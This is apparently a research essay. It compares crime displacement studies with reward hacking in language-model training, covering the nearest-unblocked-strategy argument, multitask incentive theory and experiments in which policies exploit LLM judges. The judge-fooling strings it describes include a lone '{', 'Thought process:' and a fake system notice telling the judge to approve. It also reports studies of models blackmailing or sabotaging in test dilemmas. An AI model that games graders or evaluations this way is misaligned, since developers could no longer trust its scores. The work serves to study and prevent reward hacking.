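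They estimate that the two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but that reported crime citywide rose by about 800, or 2%. This implies about 900 extra crimes on nearby streets. The estimates are far too uncertain to support the resulting ratio of nine extra crimes for every one prevented. The reduction on the treated streets was not statistically significant, and the 90% confidence interval for the citywide change includes zero.

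The estimated increase was entirely in property crime, which rose by 990 across the city while violent crime fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who runs into a patrol still wants the money and can steal on another street, whereas a fight that a patrol prevents may not happen later or elsewhere. The published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), again reports signs that property crime moved nearby, and concludes that the two measures are unlikely to have reduced total crime by more than 2%. Its abstract does not mention the fall in homicide and rape that the earlier version had called promising.

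Differences between the two experiments could explain some of the gap in their results. The Jersey City police arrested and prosecuted offenders in two places with severe problems, while the Bogotá patrols went about their normal duties, often on streets with only moderate crime. The trials also differed in what they could detect. The 900 extra crimes in Bogotá, if real, were spread over some 78,000 streets, or about one for every 86 streets in eight months. A study of a few hot spots and the blocks around them would almost certainly miss an increase spread that thinly. Blattman and colleagues note that half of all hot-spot studies have fewer than about 30 hot spots in each group, and that the studies' combined results are compatible with even large harmful spillovers.

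### How close the alternatives are

Cornish and Clarke argued in 1987 that displacement depends on the "choice-structuring properties" of crimes, the features that make a crime attractive or unattractive to a particular offender, such as effort, skill, risk and payoff. As Hesseling explains, the theory predicts displacement only when another crime meets the same need and involves similar effort, skill and risk.

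Steering locks fit this prediction well. All new cars sold in England had to have one from January 1971. The risk of theft fell to about a third of its earlier level for new cars but almost doubled for older ones. An older car without a lock was an excellent substitute, since a thief could steal it with the same skills and use it for the same purposes. Most cars on the road were still unprotected.

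A German law that required motorcyclists to wear helmets had a different outcome. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse would probably have to ride it without a helmet, which could attract police attention. The law made no difference to theft until mid-1980, when riders without helmets began to face fines. Motorcycle theft then fell, while car theft rose only slightly and bicycle theft fell markedly. Neither vehicle is as close a substitute for a motorcycle as an older car is for a new one, because stealing a car takes different skills and a bicycle is much slower.

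Researchers on displacement have also studied suicide, because a change in the British gas supply provided an unusually clear test. During the 1960s and 1970s, household gas in England and Wales gradually lost its toxic carbon monoxide. Suicides by gas fell almost to zero and the overall suicide rate fell by about 30%, so other methods did not fully replace gas.

It is harder to tell whether other methods of suicide partly replaced gas. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that as the carbon monoxide content of gas fell, suicides by gas fell in every age and sex group, but suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. This looks like displacement unless the other suicides would have risen anyway. They may have, because Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that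 suicide by other methods rose and fell closely with unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, likewise conclude that the rise in other methods in Scotland and the Netherlands only coincided with the change in gas.

A correlation between two trends over 25 years cannot rule out some displacement. Hesseling's review lists the gas studies as finding no displacement, which is a stronger conclusion than this evidence supports. Total suicides in England and Wales still fell substantially, even if the whole rise in other methods was displacement.

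When British banks introduced chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, stolen or copied cards became much harder to use in shops. Criminals still had a close substitute, which was to order by phone or online, where no terminal read the chip and they needed only the card's details. This kind of fraud grew in the following years, but online shopping was also growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened without the chips.

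### How much a measure closes off

Hesseling noticed that most of the measures that didn't displace crime covered a whole neighbourhood, city or country, which leaves offenders fewer unprotected targets within reach. Narrow measures can push offenders from one target to the next. On some Dutch housing estates, burglars moved to the storage rooms after the main entrance was fitted with a lock. Once the storage rooms had locks too, two offenders turned to nearby car parks. In Australia, banks that hired guards seem to have pushed robbers towards less protected branches in the same area.

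The type of measure can matter as well as its coverage. At a market in Birmingham, England, where thieves took purses from shopping bags, the police first sent in undercover officers. Poyner and Webb concluded that this only moved the thefts elsewhere. The market then improved its lighting and widened the gaps between stalls, which made it harder to steal unnoticed in a crowd. Within two years, thefts fell from 112 to 33 and did not rise in nearby markets.

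Some narrow measures have also reduced crimes they did not target. A chain of electronics shops in New Jersey began counting its camcorders and video recorders every day to stop employees from stealing them. Those thefts ended, and employees also stole fewer portable disc players and car stereos, which were not counted daily. In 1965, New York City raised the number of transit police from 1,219 to more than 3,100 and had them patrol the subway from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Robberies fell sharply during the day too.

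Offenders in these cases may not have known exactly what the measure covered. A car thief, by contrast, could judge from a car's age whether it was likely to have a steering lock. Offenders can work around a measure more easily when they know its limits. Blattman and colleagues cite an Indian trial of police checkpoints for drunk driving in which drivers took other routes. According to EGAP's *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, the researchers who ran that trial think drivers had learned where the checkpoints were.

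### Committed and adaptive offenders

Roger Matthews studied two police campaigns against street prostitution in London that had opposite results, and he attributed the difference to how committed the women were to the trade. In Finsbury Park, many had travelled in by train for the day and were only marginally attached to it. Most gave it up when police patrols and road closures made it harder, and Matthews found little displacement. In another part of the city, where the women were more committed, a similar campaign led them to work in other places and at other times.

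Interviews with burglars support this. Bennett and Wright interviewed 128 people in prison for burglary in Britain, about half of whom had at some time failed to complete a break-in. Of these, 43% said they had gone on to burgle somewhere else, and 41% said they had given up, at least for a while. In a Dutch study, 72% of burglars who had failed to get into a house said they chose another target. These figures probably overstate displacement among offenders in general, since studies of prisoners mostly reach people with long criminal careers. They also describe what burglars did after a single failed attempt, when another house is usually close by, rather than after a lasting change to a whole area.

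A committed offender may also invent a new method. Paul Ekblom studied what happened after 1,300 London post offices put up screens between cashiers and customers. Robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. But failed attempts increased as robbers tried other methods, most often threatening the cashier with a gun from the other side of the screen. Ekblom thought these threats tended to fail because the screen put the robber at a psychological disadvantage. The screens clearly reduced robbery, but the new method may have been more frightening or dangerous for staff.

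Similar defences can provoke different responses. After German banks improved their security, robbers used masks, guns and hostages more often, and some turned to businesses such as drugstores. In Switzerland, bulletproof screens made bank robberies less violent, although some robbers moved to less protected branches.

Organised criminals have more ways to adapt because they can recruit other people. CREST describes how port employees in Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened its security. They could bypass the security checks or provide access cards. Blattman and colleagues cite a study which found that drug trafficking in Mexico moved to neighbouring municipalities when the authorities stepped up enforcement. Trafficking brings large, continuous profits, which give traffickers a reason to look for alternatives and the money to pay for them.

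### What evaluations can miss

Offenders may need time to find an alternative, and many evaluations end too soon to detect this. On the New York subway, the unexpected fall in daytime robberies lasted only about eight months. Robberies then increased, faster by day than during the hours when the extra officers were on duty. An evaluation that stopped after six months would have reported a lasting benefit at all hours. The Bogotá measures lasted eight months, and the Jersey City observers left within a month or two of the police operation ending.

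Displaced crime may also move beyond the area researchers check. Most studies check a ring of streets around the target, on the theory that offenders prefer places they know. But people also know places outside their own neighbourhood. One study found that offenders released from prison were more likely to commit crimes near both their current and former homes. A wider ring would include more such places, but also more unrelated crime. Even a randomized trial does not fully solve the problem, because random assignment makes the target areas comparable with the control areas, but the streets around a target may still differ from the streets used for comparison.

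Police records also miss many crimes. In a survey of about 24,000 people in Bogotá, only about 27% of victims of most kinds of crime said they had reported it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may switch to crimes that victims rarely report or police rarely record, such as shoplifting or internet fraud. An evaluation based on police records would then show a reduction even if total crime had stayed the same.

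Changes of tactic are especially easy to miss because a burglary is counted the same way however the burglar got in. Guerette and Bowers found only 49 checks for such changes among the observations they reviewed, and judged most of the evaluations too poorly designed to give a reliable answer. One of the few good tests, by Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield in 2004, studied an area where new gates closed off the alleys behind houses. After a delay, more of the remaining burglars got in through the front, but crime in the area still fell substantially.

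## Reasons to expect displacement in an optimizer, and reasons not to

Offenders sometimes give up when a measure blocks them. A perfect optimizer would instead switch to the remaining option with the highest reward, so blocking its best exploit would end the gaming only if honest work earned the next-highest reward. Training falls well short of perfect optimization, and how much displacement to expect depends largely on the size of that gap.

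### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers use the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for the close variant that replaces a blocked behaviour. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on an AI alignment reference site, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable it considers giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug they can list, and it starts to research a new one. They penalize it for forcing any drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin.

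In each round, the AI's scoring rule, *U*, has a best attainable option, *X*, that the programmers find unacceptable. They add a penalty, *P*, which lowers the score of *X* and anything else it covers but leaves all other scores unchanged. An option that closely resembles *X* but falls just outside *P* probably still has whatever made *X* score well, so it is likely to rank near the top. The AI may behave well for a while because it cannot yet think of such an option or carry it out, but it switches once it can.

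The argument depends on three premises. First, the space of options must be rich. In tic-tac-toe, programmers could forbid the centre square and then check that no other square serves the same purpose, but they cannot check every drug or every computer program. Second, the search must be able to find the variant. Arbital's argument concerns an AI that picks actions for their consequences, but any search that might find the variant would do. Third, the underlying objective must stay the same, so that the penalty removes one way of scoring but not the incentive to score. Chess programmers avoid the problem because they can define a win exactly, so they never need to patch the definition.

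In a comment on the page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing a goal while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed". He took this as a reason to expect that nobody would build a system that way. But developers of language models do something similar when they keep a list of known exploits and add to it during training.

Arbital cites people who obey the letter of the law as evidence that the problem occurs in practice. After a government bans a profitable practice, a similar one that barely complies often replaces it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning do the same. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with later amendments removed. A language model proposed strategies, a simulator scored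 them, and training reinforced the best. After each round, the system wrote a patch for every successful loophole, added it to the prompt, and gave no reward to later strategies that violated it.

In five of the environments, Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds. The best scores levelled off early, but the model kept finding new loopholes. In the environments for drug patents and credit cards, later strategies kept the original mechanism and adapted to the wording of the patches, much as Arbital's argument predicts. With training, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, compared with 43% when it was only prompted with its growing list of patches.

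These results show that variants exist and that a model can find them during training. They do not show how much gaming the patches displaced, because Liu and colleagues did not train a model without patches for comparison. Their reward also gave a bonus to any permitted strategy that beat the previous best score, which encouraged the model to keep searching for better ones. The strategies were written plans that another language model scored, so they did not have to work in practice.

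### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a system could avoid displacement by generalizing from specific prohibitions. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they go on to forbid blue vases, then red ones, and so on. The robot could instead treat these patches as examples and infer that it should not break any vases. It has to generalize anyway, since even the first patch must cover white vases in every room and every light. Armstrong hoped that a system with enough varied patches might infer restrictions that nobody had written down.

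Under this proposal, the premise that the objective stays the same may not hold. If the system learns the general rule, it stops favouring the near variants as well as the original. Neural networks often generalize well, and "don't break vases" is a simpler rule than a list of vase colours. But the rule that people intend is not always the simplest one that fits their examples. After a series of penalties for hardcoded answers, both "solve the problem properly" and "avoid whatever the detector recognises" fit the evidence.

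Researchers at Anthropic found that examples alone do not determine which rule a model learns. They first trained models on different statements of values, then fine-tuned them on the same examples of cheese preferences. The models then applied different values to subjects such as art and transport, each in line with its earlier training. A list of patches could likewise teach different rules to different models.

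In a more demanding test, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a competitor's research. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Including the AI's ethical reasoning in the transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

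Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. This matched the best results on the original test with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in an automated audit. So a model can learn something more general than its training cases, but examples of the right behaviour may not be enough unless they convey the reasons for it. However, blackmail in a story is quite different from reward hacking, and most of these experiments trained the model to imitate written examples. Kutasov and colleagues do report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

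*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced a coding environment for studying reward hacking, gives more direct support to Armstrong's hope. Training with a penalty for detected hacks also reduced hacking on other sets of programming problems. As the penalty increased, the total hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another. The rates could have fallen the same way if the model had learned only to avoid the penalized exploit and carried that habit to new problems, so a stricter test would block one exploit and count how often the model uses different ones.

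### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists have raised a similar concern. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer (the principal) who wants a worker (the agent) to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The schemes can also encourage cheating. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test, which is similar to a model hardcoding the answers to its tests.

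In the simplest version of the model, the worker divides effort between two tasks. An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the worker spends it on whichever pays more. If the employer can measure only one task, any bonus for that task draws all the effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of the kind they consider is a fixed wage with no bonus.

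A fixed wage works because the worker will do a certain amount of good work without a bonus, but the equivalent in training, a constant reward, gives the policy nothing to learn from. The theory is more useful for predicting when effort shifts between tasks, which happens only if the tasks compete for it. When effort on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the first increases both, and removing the bonus reduces both. Exploits that share a first step might work this way, so the economics allows for diffusion as well as displacement.

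Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. In their model an output has *N* qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them, where *K* is smaller than *N*. The AI has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the qualities. More effort on a quality always improves it, but by less and less. The developers value quality *i* at weight *wᵢ*, and the evaluation rewards it at weight *rᵢ*. The AI behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

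- λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)*wᵢ* if it does not

The number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation, rather than the developers' own goals, drives the AI's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the AI never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the developers would want, and puts in strictly less whenever every quality gets some effort. The total value of the output is therefore lower than it could be. The proof compares the AI with an ideal rather than with the same AI before a repair, but the same equations can show what a repair would do.

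Suppose developers care equally about whether a program passes the visible tests, works on new inputs and is easy to maintain. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, with λ = 0.5 and all the *w* and *r* weights equal to 1. If the reward covers only the visible tests, the effective weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Effort is proportional to their squares, so 67% goes to the visible tests and 17% to each of the others. If the developers then add performance on new inputs to the reward, 44% goes to the visible tests, 44% to new inputs and 11% to maintainability. In this example, the repair displaces a third of the effort that went to maintainability, which is still unmeasured, but it is worth making because total value rises from 1.63 to 1.67, out of a possible 1.73.

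Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index for each quality, which is the AI's effective weight divided by the developers' weight. They state that, when effort is equally productive everywhere, a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but this is not always true because all the qualities share one budget. For example, if two qualities are equally valued, λ is again 0.5, and the evaluation covers only the first with a weight of 0.8, the first quality's index is 0.9. With square roots as before, it still gets 76% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%, because the unmeasured quality's index is even lower.

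Their second main result is about AI agents that use tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 20 tools create at least 210. Developers who could check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 48% with 20. As tools are added, coverage tends towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. A test of the finished product might check many interactions at once, but Wang and Huang object that a single score gives only one dimension of feedback. This objection is hard to reconcile with their own model, in which the AI responds to a single number, a weighted sum of many qualities.

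They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug", but their proof shows only that some neglect remains as long as some qualities go unmeasured and λ is above zero. That neglect could be slight, and slightly neglecting maintainability is very different from editing a test file. They also assume that the AI has already found the best way to divide its effort, but a policy has to come across an exploit before training can reinforce it.

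### Three options and the problem of discovery

A small example shows why whether a policy finds an exploit matters as much as how much reward the exploit earns. Suppose every attempt earns a reward of either 1 or 0, and the policy can do the task as intended, use exploit A, or use exploit B. The table gives the average reward for each option.

| Situation | Honest work | Exploit A | Exploit B | Best option |
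|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Exploit A |
| Developers block A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | Exploit B |
| Developers block A and honest work earns more | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | Honest work |

A perfect optimizer uses exploit A in every attempt until the developers block it, then uses exploit B in every attempt, so the displacement share is 100%. If honest work instead earns 0.8, more than B does, blocking A ends the gaming. The developers might raise what honest work earns to that level by choosing easier tasks or by first training the model to solve the hard ones.

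Honest work often earns much less than an exploit. In an early run from the work behind *Maco-RL*, models recovered finished code from the working environment in 12% of attempts at one set of tasks. Those attempts made up 43% of the ones that earned reward, so at most about 19% of the other attempts earned any. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) traces hacking to the same imbalance. Its policy could not earn enough reward by solving problems correctly and shifted towards rewriting the tests.

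A single repair may not be enough to make honest work score highest. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system in which an adversary looks for bad answers that score well against a list of grading criteria, and a repair step then rewrites the criteria. The honest answer scored highest in 0.1% of 2,796 tasks before the repair and in 33% after it. In the other two-thirds, a perfect optimizer would still have chosen a different answer. Further rounds of attack and repair can close exploits that the first rewrite still permits.

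All of this assumes that the policy finds B. Suppose training collects 256 attempts per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 attempts. If the policy tries B once in every 100 attempts, B appears two or three times per step and earns about 18 rewards in the first ten steps. If the policy tries B once in every 100,000 attempts, and training on other behaviour does not change that rate, there is a 46% chance that B never appears and a 58% chance that it never earns a reward. The table is the same in both cases, but the second policy will probably learn to work honestly, because training has only honest work to reinforce. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, a policy that had not been primed to hack produced known exploits only five times in 76,800 attempts, and exploitation never took hold.

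A delay in discovering B can also change the outcome, because training meanwhile makes the policy better at honest work, whose average reward may climb from 0.4 to 0.8. If B appears only after that, it earns less than the typical attempt, and training will on average make it rarer. But if the tasks are too hard and honest work stays at 0.4, delay gives little protection, because with ten times as many attempts, the chance of never seeing the rare version of B falls from 46% to about 0.05%.

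*Reward is not the optimization target* helps explain why discovery matters so much. It argues that reward usually strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than giving the model the goal of obtaining reward. On this view, a policy that loses exploit A keeps producing its usual range of outputs rather than looking for the next-best source of reward, and training strengthens the outputs that score. The search that Arbital's argument requires then comes mostly from random variation between attempts, which finds common behaviours quickly and rare ones slowly or never.

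### How offenders differ from trained policies

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) asks whether theories of human crime will be enough to explain misconduct by AI agents that interact with one another. The same doubt applies to displacement, because several things that limit it among human offenders are absent from training.

Offenders get tired and frightened, which is partly why Jersey City's drug dealers stayed put and why many burglars gave up for a while after a failed break-in. Training has no equivalent of fatigue or fear, and a failed attempt uses only some computing time. Displacement is therefore more likely in training, and the low rates in crime studies may understate it. Fear also explains some of the diffusion in those studies, and that part will not carry over to training.

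A policy in training also makes far more attempts than any offender could, which helps it find the exact limits of a block. With hundreds of attempts per step, it will soon produce some that the block catches and some that it misses, and the two kinds will receive different rewards. Findings of diffusion that depended on offenders not knowing where a measure ended are therefore unlikely to apply to a block that stays in place for a long run.

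A new criminal method spreads slowly among a city's many offenders. In training, every attempt comes from the same policy, so a few early successes with a new exploit change all later attempts. This makes displacement faster once it starts, and may also make it more uneven, with one run switching almost completely to a new exploit while another never finds it. Crime displacement is typically partial, but that may not predict what happens in any single run, even if the average over many runs looks similar.

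People can adopt a method they have never tried. A robber can hear about one from an accomplice or think it up himself. Training, by contrast, reinforces only what the policy actually produces, which makes displacement into rarely produced exploits less likely. This limit is weaker for language models than for simpler systems, because their training data describes many exploits and they can reason about an obstacle during an attempt. A capable model that finds the test file locked may immediately come up with another method.

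Developers also have more control than the police do, which makes displacement less likely. They can increase the reward for doing a task as intended, whereas the police can do little about a burglar's job prospects. They can apply a block to every task at once, leaving none unprotected. They can also discard a policy that has learned to hack and restart from an earlier copy, provided they also repair the fault it exploited. But they have to notice an exploit before they can do any of this.

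The most transferable idea from criminology is the importance of close substitutes, such as the older cars that thieves turned to when new ones had steering locks. For a policy, a close substitute is an exploit that it already produces fairly often and that earns more reward than doing the task as intended. Developers can't reliably identify close substitutes by how similar two exploits look.

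## Which exploit a policy finds next

Before training, developers can look for close substitutes by measuring how often the policy produces each exploit and how often the grader accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found* tested whether these two measurements together predict which exploit a policy will adopt, then blocked some exploits to see what replaced them.

The policy in these experiments solves maths problems, and a language model judge compares its answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found this weakness even in large models such as GPT-4o. That paper is also the source of one of the 14 patterns in the experiments, an answer consisting only of the words "Thought process:". Other patterns include a lone "{", a string of random characters, the single word "True", a fake system notice that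 tells the judge to approve the answer, and a claim that the writer's "advanced algorithms" have confirmed it.

### Propensity, false positives and exposure

The policy's propensity for a pattern is the share of its answers that follow the pattern before reinforcement learning begins. The judge's false-positive rate (FPR) for a pattern is the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded uses to expect per training step at the start, calculated by multiplying propensity, FPR and the number of answers per step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and is accepted by the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1.

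The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced the patterns on its own. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted every one would have given a total exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three versions of the policy, which kept propensity from simply following FPR.

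They then did 36 main runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. Three of the runs used an unseeded policy as a control. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers of that kind, accepted by the judge, had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure (the product of FPR and propensity) in all 12, but the highest FPR in six and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had the highest exposure without having the highest FPR or propensity.

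A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted how easily the policy could exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a fine-tuned version of another judge, grades the policy's ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepts a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

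Exposure also predicted when a pattern would take off. Each pattern that took off first had already collected a few hundred rewards, so a pattern with twice the exposure needed about half as many steps. The seeded patterns together made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, probably far more than real training data would contain. The researchers therefore built six more policies with only two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern would take off first and either FPR or propensity predicted the other. In all six runs, the pattern predicted by exposure took off first.

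*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, also supports the idea that whether a policy can reach an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slowed learning, whereas false positives that the policy could learn to trigger led to stagnation or collapse, sometimes even when the initial error rate was low. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

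The exploit a policy finds can also determine how much its performance suffers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study Gupta and Joshi cover, Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and mostly kept calculating properly. With "python", it wrote code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. If a block pushed a policy from the first exploit to the second, the policy could lose its ability to do the task even though the number of exploits stayed the same.

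### What happened when one pattern was masked

*Which Loopholes Get Found* simulated a patch by repeating four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern from the first step onward. The judge, random seed and recipe for the starting policy stayed the same, so each original run serves as a control, and the four repeats directly test displacement through retraining.

All four runs still ended in exploitation. In two of them, the researchers masked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run, so the mask had blocked an exploit the policy was not going to adopt. In the other two, they masked the pattern the policy had originally exploited. Exploitation moved to a different pattern and began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. The researchers evaluated the policy every 10 steps, so the shorter delay is the smallest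 they could have detected.

The researchers recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the new winning exploit in three of the four runs. Those exploits took off at steps 60, 80 and 50, compared with predicted steps of 55, 61 and 66. FPR alone predicted none of them.

The two runs in which the original winning pattern was masked are strong evidence that displacement can be quick, but weaker evidence of how large it is. The results include the winning pattern and when it took off, but not the total amount of gaming with and without the mask, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the gaming was displaced. A rise of five points is enough to count as exploitation, and a masked run could reach that threshold with much less gaming than its control.

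The policy also had other exploits to switch to because the researchers had planted them. It exploited nothing in the three control runs without planted patterns. A policy with one common exploit and no others available might respond to a mask quite differently. Larger models might have more substitutes, including some outside the 14 patterns.

### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

The researchers labeled problems hard if the original policy solved them once or twice in eight tries, and easy if it solved them five to seven times. Across 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, exploitation occurred in seven of the runs on hard problems and none of the runs on easy ones. Even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems, although the judges were no more likely to reject them there.

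The difference lies in how GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers to a prompt, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

The 7 appears because the training software uses the sample standard deviation, which makes the values slightly smaller in magnitude than the population standard deviation would. A rejected answer receives a negative advantage, −√(7*q* / (8(1 − *q*))).

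| Share accepted, *q* | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (one answer in eight) | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 21% (typical of the hard problems) | 1.81 | −0.48 |
| 50% | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 64% (typical of the easy problems) | 0.70 | −1.25 |
| 87.5% (seven answers in eight) | 0.35 | −2.47 |

An accepted exploit therefore carries about 2.6 times as much weight on a typical hard problem as on an easy one. The net effect of training also depends on the penalty for rejected exploits. If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, its average advantage on hard problems is 0.6 × 1.81 − 0.4 × 0.48, or about 0.9, so training strengthens it. On easy problems the average is about −0.08, so training slightly weakens it. In general, training strengthens a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers.

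This helps explain the masking run in which exposure predicted the wrong exploit. The fake system notice ranked first by exposure, and the judge accepted it 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the notice had an average advantage of less than 0.1 and did not spread. The claim about advanced algorithms spread instead. It ranked third by exposure, but the judge accepted it 61% of the time, which gave it an average advantage of about 0.75. A refined score that combines propensity with average advantage came closer but still ranked it second.

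The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, and the researchers did not train on hard and easy problems from a single collection, so something other than difficulty could have contributed to the gap.

The formula also predicts that blocking one exploit partway through training can strengthen the reinforcement of another. Suppose seven of every eight answers use exploit A and the judge accepts all seven. If the eighth uses exploit B and the judge rejects it, B receives a heavy penalty. Even when B is one of seven accepted answers in a group, its advantage is only 0.35. Once the developers block A, B may be the only accepted answer in its group, with an advantage of 2.47. Each success with B would then count seven times as much, unless honest answers also start to succeed. This prediction is untested because the masks in these experiments were in place from the start.

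### Striking out the top exploit

Developers could use exposures to estimate what will happen after a repair. Suppose an audit of a judge and a policy on hard problems finds four patterns, and each step has 256 answers.

| Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone "{" | 4.0% | 60% | 6.1 |
| "Thought process:" | 1.2% | 85% | 2.6 |
| Fake system notice | 4.0% | 10% | 1.0 |
| "True" | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

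The policy will probably exploit "{" first. If the developers block only that pattern, exploitation will probably move to "Thought process:", which has the next-highest exposure, 2.6. That is above 1.92, the lowest exposure at which a policy exploited a pattern in the main runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found*. In the seeded runs on hard problems, policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 13 runs whose top exposure was at least 1.92 and in none of the eight runs below it. The timing formula fitted to the main runs predicts that exploitation would start at about step 43 for "{" and step 105 for "Thought process:".

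If the developers block both, the highest remaining exposure is 1.0, and the threshold predicts no exploitation within 300 steps. This prediction is untested for blocked exploits, because none of the four masks brought the top exposure below 1.92.

The threshold also doesn't protect against takeovers later in a run, because exposure describes the policy before training, and training changes the policy. In four of the runs with only two seeded patterns, the pattern with the lower exposure had the higher FPR, and in three of those four it still took over.

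| Run | First exploited pattern (exposure) | Onset | Other pattern (exposure) | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Advanced algorithms" claim (3.33) | Step 60 | Empty explanation (1.35) | None |
| 2 | "Advanced algorithms" claim (3.37) | Step 50 | Empty explanation (0.89) | Step 70 |
| 3 | "{" (4.33) | Step 40 | "Thought process:" (1.46) | Step 50 |
| 4 | "{" (4.55) | Step 40 | "Thought process:" (1.24) | Step 170 |

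All of the later patterns started below 1.92. They could still take over because the first exploit raised the average acceptance rate, which other answers had to beat. In run 3, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers at the start, so "{" and "Thought process:" both did better than average. As "{" filled the groups, the average approached the acceptance rate of "{", which was 69% in the initial audit. The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so it could still beat the average, and by step 300 it had replaced "{". In run 1, the better-accepted pattern had disappeared from the policy's answers before it could benefit.

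In six runs, including two main runs and one masked run, a later pattern took over from the first. Each time, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. Developers who rank the remaining exploits by exposure should therefore also look at rarer ones with a high FPR. In the example above, "True" may be a greater long-term risk than the fake system notice, even though its exposure is lower. The judge accepts the notice less often than a typical answer to a hard problem, so training would tend to make the notice rarer.

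Run 3 also shows how a takeover could be mistaken for displacement. "Thought process:" spread without any block on "{", but if developers had blocked "{" at step 45, they might have attributed the spread to the block.

It is also unclear what would have happened in run 3 if the researchers had masked "{" from the start. The exposure of "Thought process:" was 1.46, so the threshold predicts no exploitation. The timing formula predicts that exploitation would begin around step 190, but this extends the formula below the exposures it was fitted to. Nobody has tested either prediction. The conflict between them is a reason to treat 1.92 as the lowest value seen in one set of runs rather than a safe limit.

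### When rare exploits still spread

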